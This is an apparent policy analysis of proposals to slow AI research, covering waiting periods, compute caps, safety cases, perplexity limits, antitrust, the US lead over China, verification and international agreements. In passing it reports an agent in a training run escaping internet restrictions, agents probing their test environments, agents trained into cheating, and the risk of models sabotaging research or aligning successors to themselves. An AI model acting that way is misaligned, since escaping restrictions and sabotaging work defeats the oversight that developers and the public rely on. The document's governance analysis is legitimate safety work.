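| Perplexity limit | How well a pretrained model predicts text | Undecided | An agreed score | Distort the score; improve the model after pretraining |

### Waiting periods

Amodei wants legislation to include a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement. He sees the use of AI in AI research as a spectrum, from writing code that filters data to building successors without human intervention, and wants to draw a line somewhere in between. In the passage that Lifland quotes, he suggests requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially.

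The company could still test the new model, and the waiting period alone would not stop it from selling the model. Its staff would have two or three months to find a fault before the model began writing code and grading data for its successor.

If a waiting period applied only to "significantly" more capable models, a company could avoid it by improving its model slightly every week, since no version might count as significantly more capable than the last. SB 27, a bill that a California senator introduced on 8 December, would instead start the waiting period at the last change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) explains that until the period ends, the company could only train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security. A company that updated its model every week would therefore always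 be doing research with a version at least as old as the waiting period. The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer delay, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also postpone when a model could sabotage the research or align the next model to itself. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls such a rule a lag and distinguishes it from a freeze, which keeps every model above a chosen capability level out of AI research. Under a lag, the models companies use for research keep improving, but companies can use each one only after a delay.

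A company could break any of these rules by running a new model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that even a waiting period requires audited records of how companies use their compute.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. That pause may matter to customers, but it does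 not slow the feedback loop if Anthropic keeps using the unreleased models in its own research.

### A simple example

Suppose each generation of models improves a company's software 1.5-fold, and work on the next generation cannot begin until the wait is over. With a 90-day cycle and no wait, the company completes about 4.06 generations a year (365/90), and its software improves about 5.2-fold (1.5^4.06). A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, lengthens the cycle to 165 days and reduces the year's gain to about 2.5-fold.

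| Cycle before any wait | Gain in a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 5.2-fold | 4.1-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 30 days | 139-fold | 29-fold | 4.1-fold |

A fixed wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one. Even if the rest of the cycle took almost no time, a 75-day wait would limit the company to fewer than five generations a year. At 1.5-fold per generation, that is a gain of about 7.2-fold a year. Because the wait sets a minimum generation time, Ord's theorem rules out an asymptote.

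The example overstates the effect because it assumes that all research stops during the wait, while in reality people and older models keep working and the company keeps running experiments. Suppose instead that AI multiplies the company's research labour, and the multiplier doubles every six months. With models that are 75 days old, the company has about 75% of the labour it would have had with its newest ones. If labour and experiments have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas model, research runs at √0.75, or about 87%, of its full speed. Over a year, the company loses about seven weeks of progress. In the first example, with a 90-day cycle, the company completes 45% fewer generations, a loss of more than five months.

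### The AI Futures Project's simulations

Lifland reports similarly modest delays from the AI Futures Project's simulations, which track two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
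| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

In the AI Futures Project's model, a company's capability depends on its effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency. People, AI systems and experiments all contribute to improving software, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A waiting period affects only the AI systems, because the company has to do research with ones that are some weeks out of date. It can still use all its experiment compute, which has by far the largest weight in the model once AI progress accelerates. Older AI systems therefore slow research much less than they would if it depended only on labour.

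The delays also add up differently. In the simple example, each generation adds 75 days, so four generations take 300 days longer. In the simulations, research continues during each wait, and the total delay to full automation is only about one wait. By the second milestone, it grows to nearly two waits. This is probably because AI does all the research between the milestones, and by then progress is so fast that a model a few weeks old is far behind the newest one.

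Lifland makes some assumptions that favour waiting periods. In the 60-to-90-day simulation, the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models. For the 14-day figures, Lifland assumes that the company keeps the rule throughout the acceleration, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, so a difference such as that between three and a half months and five is not very reliable.

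The AI Futures Project's model also largely failed to predict the recent speedup at Anthropic. This error may affect the simulated dates more than the delays, because each delay is the difference between two runs with the same inputs, one with the rule and one without. The delays could be affected more by an error in how strongly progress depends on experimental compute, which the group estimated by polling AI researchers. If good automated researchers can make up for scarce chips, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, keeping the best models out of research would cause longer delays than the simulations show.

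A six-week delay to a single pretraining run does little to slow the feedback loop, because the company can spend that time improving its algorithms and existing models, then start the run with better methods. Constantin quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial", and it may well be for a company that is competing for customers. The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept it up, although it sounds like a smaller concession.

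### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute affects both experiments and automated researchers, since both run on chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute a company may use to make AI more capable. The limit would cover training, experiments, data preparation, and AI agents that help with any of these. In the paper's example, this share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The share for other research, including safety research, rises from 4% to 11%.

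One rough estimate is that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. That is much longer than the simulated delay from a 60-to-90-day wait, though the two delays are not measured to exactly the same milestone.

The company would log everything that runs on its chips, sort the work by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. It could understate its capabilities work by putting some of it in another category. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), on the proposal's website, suggests that each disclosure also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the research the company says does not advance capabilities. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count towards the cap. Many projects would still be hard to classify. For example, a better way to detect when a model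 cheats during training makes the model safer and its training more effective.

The AI Futures Project's August proposals included a way to avoid much of this judgement. A company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so if it used that share to improve capabilities, its rivals could see what it had learned.

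Requiring a minimum amount of compute for safety research would not by itself slow capability progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. If the extra compute for safety is taken from customer use, the company reaches every capability on the same date as before. A rule meant to slow progress therefore has to limit capability research directly, or reserve so much compute for other uses that little is left for capability research.

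In the AI Futures Project's model, even large cuts in research compute slow progress less than proportionally. A tenfold cut makes progress about six times slower in the median run, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. At first the company trains a tenth as fast, but it keeps finding better algorithms. By the time it reaches a given capability, its software is more efficient than it would have been at that capability without the cut, so training takes less compute.

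A percentage cap also becomes less restrictive as companies buy chips. Suppose total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate at which Kwa's forecast starts. A company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would have as much research compute as before after about a year and a half. To hold research compute at the reduced level, the cap would have to fall to about 6% after one year and 2% after two. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. In that model, a single cut would delay progress, but the old rate would later return. The model assumes that no software intelligence explosion occurs, so it cannot show whether a cap would prevent one.

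Some algorithmic progress would continue under almost any cap. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. He doubts that compute caps alone would slow progress enough. Caps would most restrict the innovations that took significant resources, whose compute requirements have doubled each year. According to Josephson, the improvements that help most at scale also take the most resources to find. If so, counting innovations may understate how much progress a cap would prevent.

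Whether a cap or a wait works better depends partly on how well researchers can make up for scarce compute, which is unsettled. If they cannot, a cap is very effective and a wait does little. If they can, a wait becomes more effective and a cap less so, although the cap would still limit how many automated researchers the company could run. elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as waits or slightly better, but would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more long-term benefits. SB 27 combines the two.

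### Safety cases and capability gates

Waiting periods and compute caps slow research whether or not a particular model is dangerous. A gate instead stops a company from training or using a model if its safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. Amodei wants the government to be able to use a well-defined administrative process to block public releases, internal use and frontier training that present an unacceptable risk. He also supports gates based on capability thresholds. A company could pass these gates by improving safety and security.

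In principle, a limit on risk is the best kind, because it targets the danger directly. A company that found a good way to monitor unwritten reasoning could move faster, which a compute cap would not allow. In August the AI Futures Project called a version of this approach its best guess at the ideal regime. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would enforce a ceiling, such as less than a 1% existential risk per month. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient. The ceiling is hard to choose, however, since a 1% risk each month adds up to about 11% over a year.

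The same group now opposes relying on safety cases, because nobody can measure such a risk well. One assessor might put it at 0.1% and another at 5%, and no agreed test could settle who was right. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that even a perplexity limit would be harder to game than a requirement to write a viable safety case, because it uses a concrete measure. The doubt over whether Anthropic's research speedup had crossed the company's own threshold supports their worry, since a company with billions of dollars at stake will be tempted to resolve such doubts in its own favour.

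Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about timing and how much to rely on gates. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. But he prefers compute caps for slowing research now. A flawed safety case could let a company continue at full speed, whereas a cap would slow it even if the assessors were wrong.

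The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version of compute reallocation. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company exceeded a threshold, it would have incentives to move resources to other work, such as running existing models for more customers or developing new applications. This would avoid slowing research before the danger appeared, but someone would still have to decide when a company had crossed the threshold. If progress is accelerating, much of the research the rule was meant to slow could happen during a few months of argument over that decision.

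### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have suggested limiting how capable models become. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Further limits could follow.

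At the rate of improvement since February, it would take less than five months to get from 0.76, the figure for OpenAI's mathematics model, to 0.70. Developers would therefore have little time to agree on a limit above 0.70. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

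Perplexity is attractive because companies already measure it and it tracks pretraining gains whether people or AI systems made them. It is also related to the loss of monitorability, one of the risks a limit should address.

Kaplan replied on 4 December and welcomed the search for a shared measure. But he argued that pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". The OpenAI agents whose training had reinforced their attempts to cheat give some reason to share this concern.

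Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast at fixed perplexity as they did at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find other ways to advance.

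Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because it is usually averaged over tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models each give a word a one-in-four chance of coming next. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a one-in-two chance, its perplexity is 2, although it has predicted the word no better. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove this difference. The companies would also have to use the same test text, which Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily assemble.

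Deliberate distortion is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. If the test text contains a Z, the model will have given it zero probability, so its perplexity will be infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company could train on data that worsened the score in subtler ways, or stop training models to predict the next token. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

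Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. They argue mainly that companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one. Kaplan's objection is strongest against a limit on loss alone, and Pachocki's proposal already allows other measurements. It will be hard to find a measure of post-training that companies cannot game as easily.

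### Progress stored up behind a limit

Every speed limit lets some unused capacity build up, which could cause a burst of progress if the limit ends. Under a compute cap, the unused capacity is in the chips, and a company that went from using 15% of its compute for research back to 64% would immediately have more than four times the research compute. Under a perplexity limit, researchers can keep inventing better algorithms that they are not allowed to use fully. A company that later abandoned the limit could catch up quickly, and a rival that stole the algorithms could use them fully right away. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs.

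They think a limit can still be useful even if progress is stored up and released in a burst when the limit ends. The limit does net harm only if the harm from the burst outweighs the benefit of the earlier delay, and companies could reduce the burst by lifting the limit gradually.

Waiting periods limit how far the models held back from research can get ahead of those in use, an advantage that the simulated delays do not capture. With a 75-day wait, the gap is never more than 75 days, although that could be enough time for a great deal of progress once AI does most of the work. Research can also continue indefinitely with the wait in place. A perplexity limit, by contrast, blocks further pretraining gains until developers meet the agreed milestone, and they stand to gain more from declaring that they have met it if they have accumulated more unused algorithms by then.

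## Whether speed limits could be enforced on rival companies and countries

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals, and a country that does so may lose a military advantage. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, reasoning that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on. That reasoning suits Anthropic's commercial interests, but any careful company faces the same problem.

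### When companies would keep to an agreement

Suppose two similar companies each decide whether to slow down or race. Score the outcome in which both race as 0. If both slow down, each gains 5, because the risk they share falls. A company that slows down alone loses 10. If a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will slow down, then slowing down is worth on average

5p − 10(1 − p)

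If a rival slows down with probability *p*, a company's expected payoff from racing is *p* times what it gains by racing against a slower rival. If that gain is 2, slowing down is better once *p* is above about 77%. If the gain is 8, racing is better even when the rival is certain to slow down.

Inspections can raise *p*, so they may be enough for companies that would gain little by cheating, but companies that would gain a lot also need to face penalties. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. This suggests that it would gain little by cheating, though a company that intended to cheat might say the same thing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for both collective action among the companies and government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier.

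### OpenAI's two pauses

The clearest cases of a company slowing itself down are OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026. On 18 August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had already committed in that framework to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune (2026), and had never before paused any development over safety. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports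 that the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks while the company gathered evidence from smaller runs.

The September pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and blocked them from using tools. The pause lasted until 1 October. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned the agent's training run, planned a new one with more alignment measures, and did not rule out further pauses.

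These cases show that stopping is technically easy. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But safety work uses resources. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI estimates its monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors.

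The pauses are much weaker evidence of whether a company would obey a limit it disliked. OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when it was safe to resume. In August, Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. 刘 quotes some online commenters who suspect that "paused for safety" could become a cover story for training runs that have gone badly, since outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

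OpenAI paused for two weeks while under commercial pressure. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, which disappointed some investors, while Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. The pause is some evidence that a company will accept a commercial disadvantage for safety. But two weeks is too short for a rival to take many customers, and a speed limit would last for years.

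### Outside assessors with access to the companies

If outsiders cannot tell why a company has paused, one solution is to let some of them work inside it. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about speed, and compares them to the supervisors who work alongside staff in some banks. Chan and colleagues add the example of nuclear power, where the US regulator stations inspectors at the plants.

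By the end of November, embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. OpenAI started a pilot the same month with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the rules for secure working space on the company's premises, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, and disagreements between the company and an assessor.

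An embedded evaluator could check a waiting period fairly directly by looking at which models researchers had used and asking the researchers about it. To cheat, a company would have to falsify its records and keep many employees quiet. Embedded evaluators are therefore better suited to the task than an auditor who sees only a finished report.

The comparison with banks is weaker here because AI evaluators have less power than bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have legal authority, so a bank cannot end an inspection it dislikes. AI companies currently let evaluators in by choice. This mattered in METR's investigation of Anthropic, where the company decided which of the evidence the public could read. Amodei's outline for legislation would make access compulsory, which would remove much of this weakness. Qualified evaluators would still be scarce, and METR is already assessing both companies.

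### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president praised when the White House presented its new AI policies, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The main result is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws.

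The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published these:

| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety-monitoring team inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
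| Try to have a committee of independent board members check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could also meet every deadline while speeding up its research, since none of the five commitments limits how fast capabilities advance. Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own models, did not sign.

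The accord could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce, because auditors who already know a company's systems could check its compute records much sooner than auditors starting from nothing. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the accord may never lead to a speed limit.

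### Antitrust law

Companies could agree on a speed limit among themselves, but this might be illegal. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers allege that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors.

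American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers then get less or pay more. A joint promise to delay better models looks a lot like such a restriction, and a safety motive does not automatically excuse it. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. Competition also has benefits in AI. OpenAI's leaders wrote in their November proposal that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

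But the law lets companies decide independently to slow down, even after reading a rival's essay in favour of it, and lets them jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all. The subscribers will therefore probably need to show an actual agreement. The employees' letter asks for government help and is far from being such an agreement.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. The risk is greater for an agreement on how long to delay the next model, which keeps a product from customers, than for sharing a report of an agent's escape, which helps everyone's security. Amodei writes that some of the coordination most important for pacing is legally difficult and needs government support.

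Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies discuss safety methods, but it would be a weak basis for a speed limit because private plaintiffs could still sue even if regulators approved. A law imposing the limit would be safer, since companies wouldn't need to agree on one among themselves. It would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement, although Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

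### How far ahead American companies are

American law cannot slow research in China, so the length of the American lead matters. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public in early December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

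These estimates may understate the American lead in AI research. They compare only publicly available models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they have not released, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a model that has learned to imitate a stronger one.

Some proposed limits would cause delays shorter than even a three-month lead. In simulation, a 60-to-90-day waiting period causes a delay of only about two months. A strict cap on research compute might cause a delay of a year, which is longer than any of these estimates of the lead. Opponents of a speed limit who worry about China therefore have a much better case against a strict cap than against a short waiting period.

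China also has less compute. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but Anthropic also describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial and attributes it partly to American export controls. If experiments limit the speed of research, Chinese companies will find it hard to overcome this gap with talent alone.

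### Whether American limits would also slow China

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models whose outputs they could use to train their own (distillation), and worse models and algorithms to steal.

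The strength of this reply depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. An American official told Reuters in November that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

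A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that the United States is three months ahead and slows to half its present speed. If China's progress is entirely its own, it catches up in six months. If half of its progress comes from copying and slows along with American progress, catching up takes a year. If the share is 80%, it takes two and a half years. The general formula, with *c* for the share that comes from copying and *s* for America's new speed as a fraction of the old, is

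months until China catches up = 3 / ((1 − c)(1 − s))

Unless nearly all Chinese progress comes from copying, China would eventually catch up during a long American slowdown. Overtaking would be harder, because nobody can distil an ability that no existing model has. Chinese companies would have to advance through their own research, with less compute. The AI Futures Project's reply is therefore a good answer to the fear that China would race far ahead, but a weaker one to the fear that the American lead would disappear.

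The reply also works better for some speed limits than for others. A waiting period does not stop an American company from selling its new model. A Chinese company that got around the restrictions on access could therefore distil that model, or use it for AI research, before the American company was allowed to. A limit that delayed the training or release of stronger models would not have this problem.

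Lifland accepts that domestic limits are not enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He still wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. Nobody has tried such a pause, so it is unclear whether Chinese leaders would see it as a sign of seriousness or as a chance to catch up.

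The two governments have taken one small step together. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not limit anyone's research, but Chan and colleagues recommend sharing information about incidents to build confidence. It could also help one government recognise that an escaped swarm of agents was an accident and not an attack.

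### What an inspector could check

A binding agreement would need inspections that work without trust between governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states could check compliance with rules on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips, without exposing companies' secrets. It identifies six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes.

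Having several approaches matters because each one can fail. If each of the six missed a violation half the time, and their failures were fully independent, all six would miss it in about 1.6% of cases. But a government determined to cheat would try to defeat several at once, so the failures would not be fully independent. Many of the necessary devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to fool them.

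The possible checks differ in what they reveal:

| What the inspector examines | What this can reveal | How a violation could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many there are, where they are and who owns them | Smuggled or unregistered chips |
| Data centres | Size, power use and network traffic | Small sites, or forbidden work in a permitted site |
| Workloads | How much compute each job uses, and for what | Mislabelled jobs, or one large job split into many |
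| Records and staff | Which models did the research and what they produced | False records, or employees afraid to speak |

Large training runs are relatively easy to find. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do roughly 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day in training. A three-month run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 32,000 of these chips and tens of megawatts of electricity. A country would have trouble hiding such a data centre from satellites, or its chips from anyone tracking the supply chain, though it could disguise what the data centre was for.

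### Why research on algorithms is harder to see

An experiment of 10^22 operations needs about 290 of the same chips for a day. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that is under 0.3% of a day's capacity. Satellite images and electricity bills would not reveal the experiment.

Automated research is even harder to recognise because it can use chips in much the same way as ordinary commercial work. An agent looking for a better training method runs on a finished model, just like an agent fixing a customer's website. A device that measures only power use or the general pattern of computation may not be able to tell them apart. An inspector would need to see what the agents were working on, which is the information companies most want to protect.

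The research may also produce something as small as an algorithm, which an employee can memorise and take out of the building, whereas a model's weights can take up terabytes, so moving them may leave traces. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of the data centres where automated research happens, and ways to pause particular research workloads without shutting down the whole site.

Some arms control agreements have been easier to verify than others. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory for years to check what left it. The Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s had no comparable inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. A laboratory that develops such weapons can look very much like one that develops vaccines. Research on algorithms is similarly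 hard to check, while large training runs, like missiles, are easier to monitor.

This favours some speed limits over others. An inspector checking a cap on research compute can start by counting chips, but also needs to know what each chip is used for. Checking a waiting period requires knowing which model did the work as well. In principle, companies could register a digital fingerprint of each model at the end of its training, and monitoring devices could then confirm that research jobs used only older models. But a company could still break the rule with a single unregistered group of chips.

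One reason for optimism is that the research that matters most may be easier to detect than research in general. Josephson reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find. If so, an inspector does not have to find every small experiment, because a violator would eventually need to run a large one to learn whether the idea works.

Limits are much easier to enforce within one country than between countries, because a government can demand records, question employees and punish companies that lie. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to pace development today with essentially no preparation, although preparation would make the limits less burdensome and more effective. This is plausible for a crude rule, such as requiring companies to use nearly all their compute to serve customers. Enforcing a waiting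 period would require better records than companies now have to provide.

### Plans for an international agreement

Lifland wants the United States to offer China one of two deals after pausing. The first is "Plan A", from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an international effort to pace frontier AI development as part of a wider package of policies. The second is "Plan S", from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). If China refuses both, Lifland would fall back on "Plan B".

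| Plan | Frontier development | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Slows down but continues | Cooperates as far as others can verify, while export controls stay |
| Plan A | Slows down under an international deal | Joins the deal |
| Plan S | Dangerous advances stop until they can be made safely | Leads the coalition with the United States |
| Plan B | Goes as slowly as possible without losing to China | Remains a rival that the United States tries to slow |

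Plan S has the most specific limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. An unregistered group of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned level, so hiding one small group would not be a practical way around the ban. But it would reach the monitored level in about 18 days, so small experiments could still escape notice.

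Better algorithms would also weaken the limits over time. If efficiency kept tripling each year, then in four years a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 today. Plan S therefore bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. This ban would solve the problem in principle, but it is the hardest part to verify and would require governments to restrict scientific work that needs little more than a few computers. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but conceded that AI progress could undermine it and that the political will did not exist.

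Governments would have to concede less under a slowdown than under a halt, and would keep more of the benefits of AI, which might make Plan A easier to negotiate. But a halt is easier to check, because any large training run an inspector finds is a violation. If some runs are allowed, the inspector also has to establish how capable the model is or what the company will use it for.

The plans also differ on what should come first. *AI 2040* puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project has since written that it may be better to start at home and then expand. Starting at home would let American regulators find out which records are useful and which rules companies can get around before negotiators write the requirements into a treaty. But if the negotiations failed, the United States would have given up some of its lead.

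The Toda Peace Institute objects that Amodei's coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks of this size. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability, and would eventually let an international body restrict the most dangerous systems. Countries with little AI industry have a strong claim to be heard, since a catastrophe would affect them too. But a process involving every country could easily be unfinished when that leap comes. The United States and China could agree first, and other countries could join before falling compute requirements make them good places to hide research.

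No court could force either power to keep such a deal, so the other members would have to impose penalties, such as trade sanctions or limits on chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries clarify in advance whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. Because fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke an attack, a vague threat might be worse than none. Inspectors would also need to prove violations quickly. If a violator's research were advancing ten times as fast as it does today, a six-month investigation would give it time to make five years' worth of progress.

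## Whether slower progress would reduce the risk

Even if a speed limit worked and no company or country got around it, the extra time would lower the risk only if people used it well. Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 by asking, "What would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there is now a good answer.

### Uses for the extra time

Amodei would use the time to study how models misbehave. He thinks researchers could learn little about this from the models of 2023, but he calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, researchers could look for the point in training at which agents began probing their test environments, change the training, and see whether the next agents still probed theirs.

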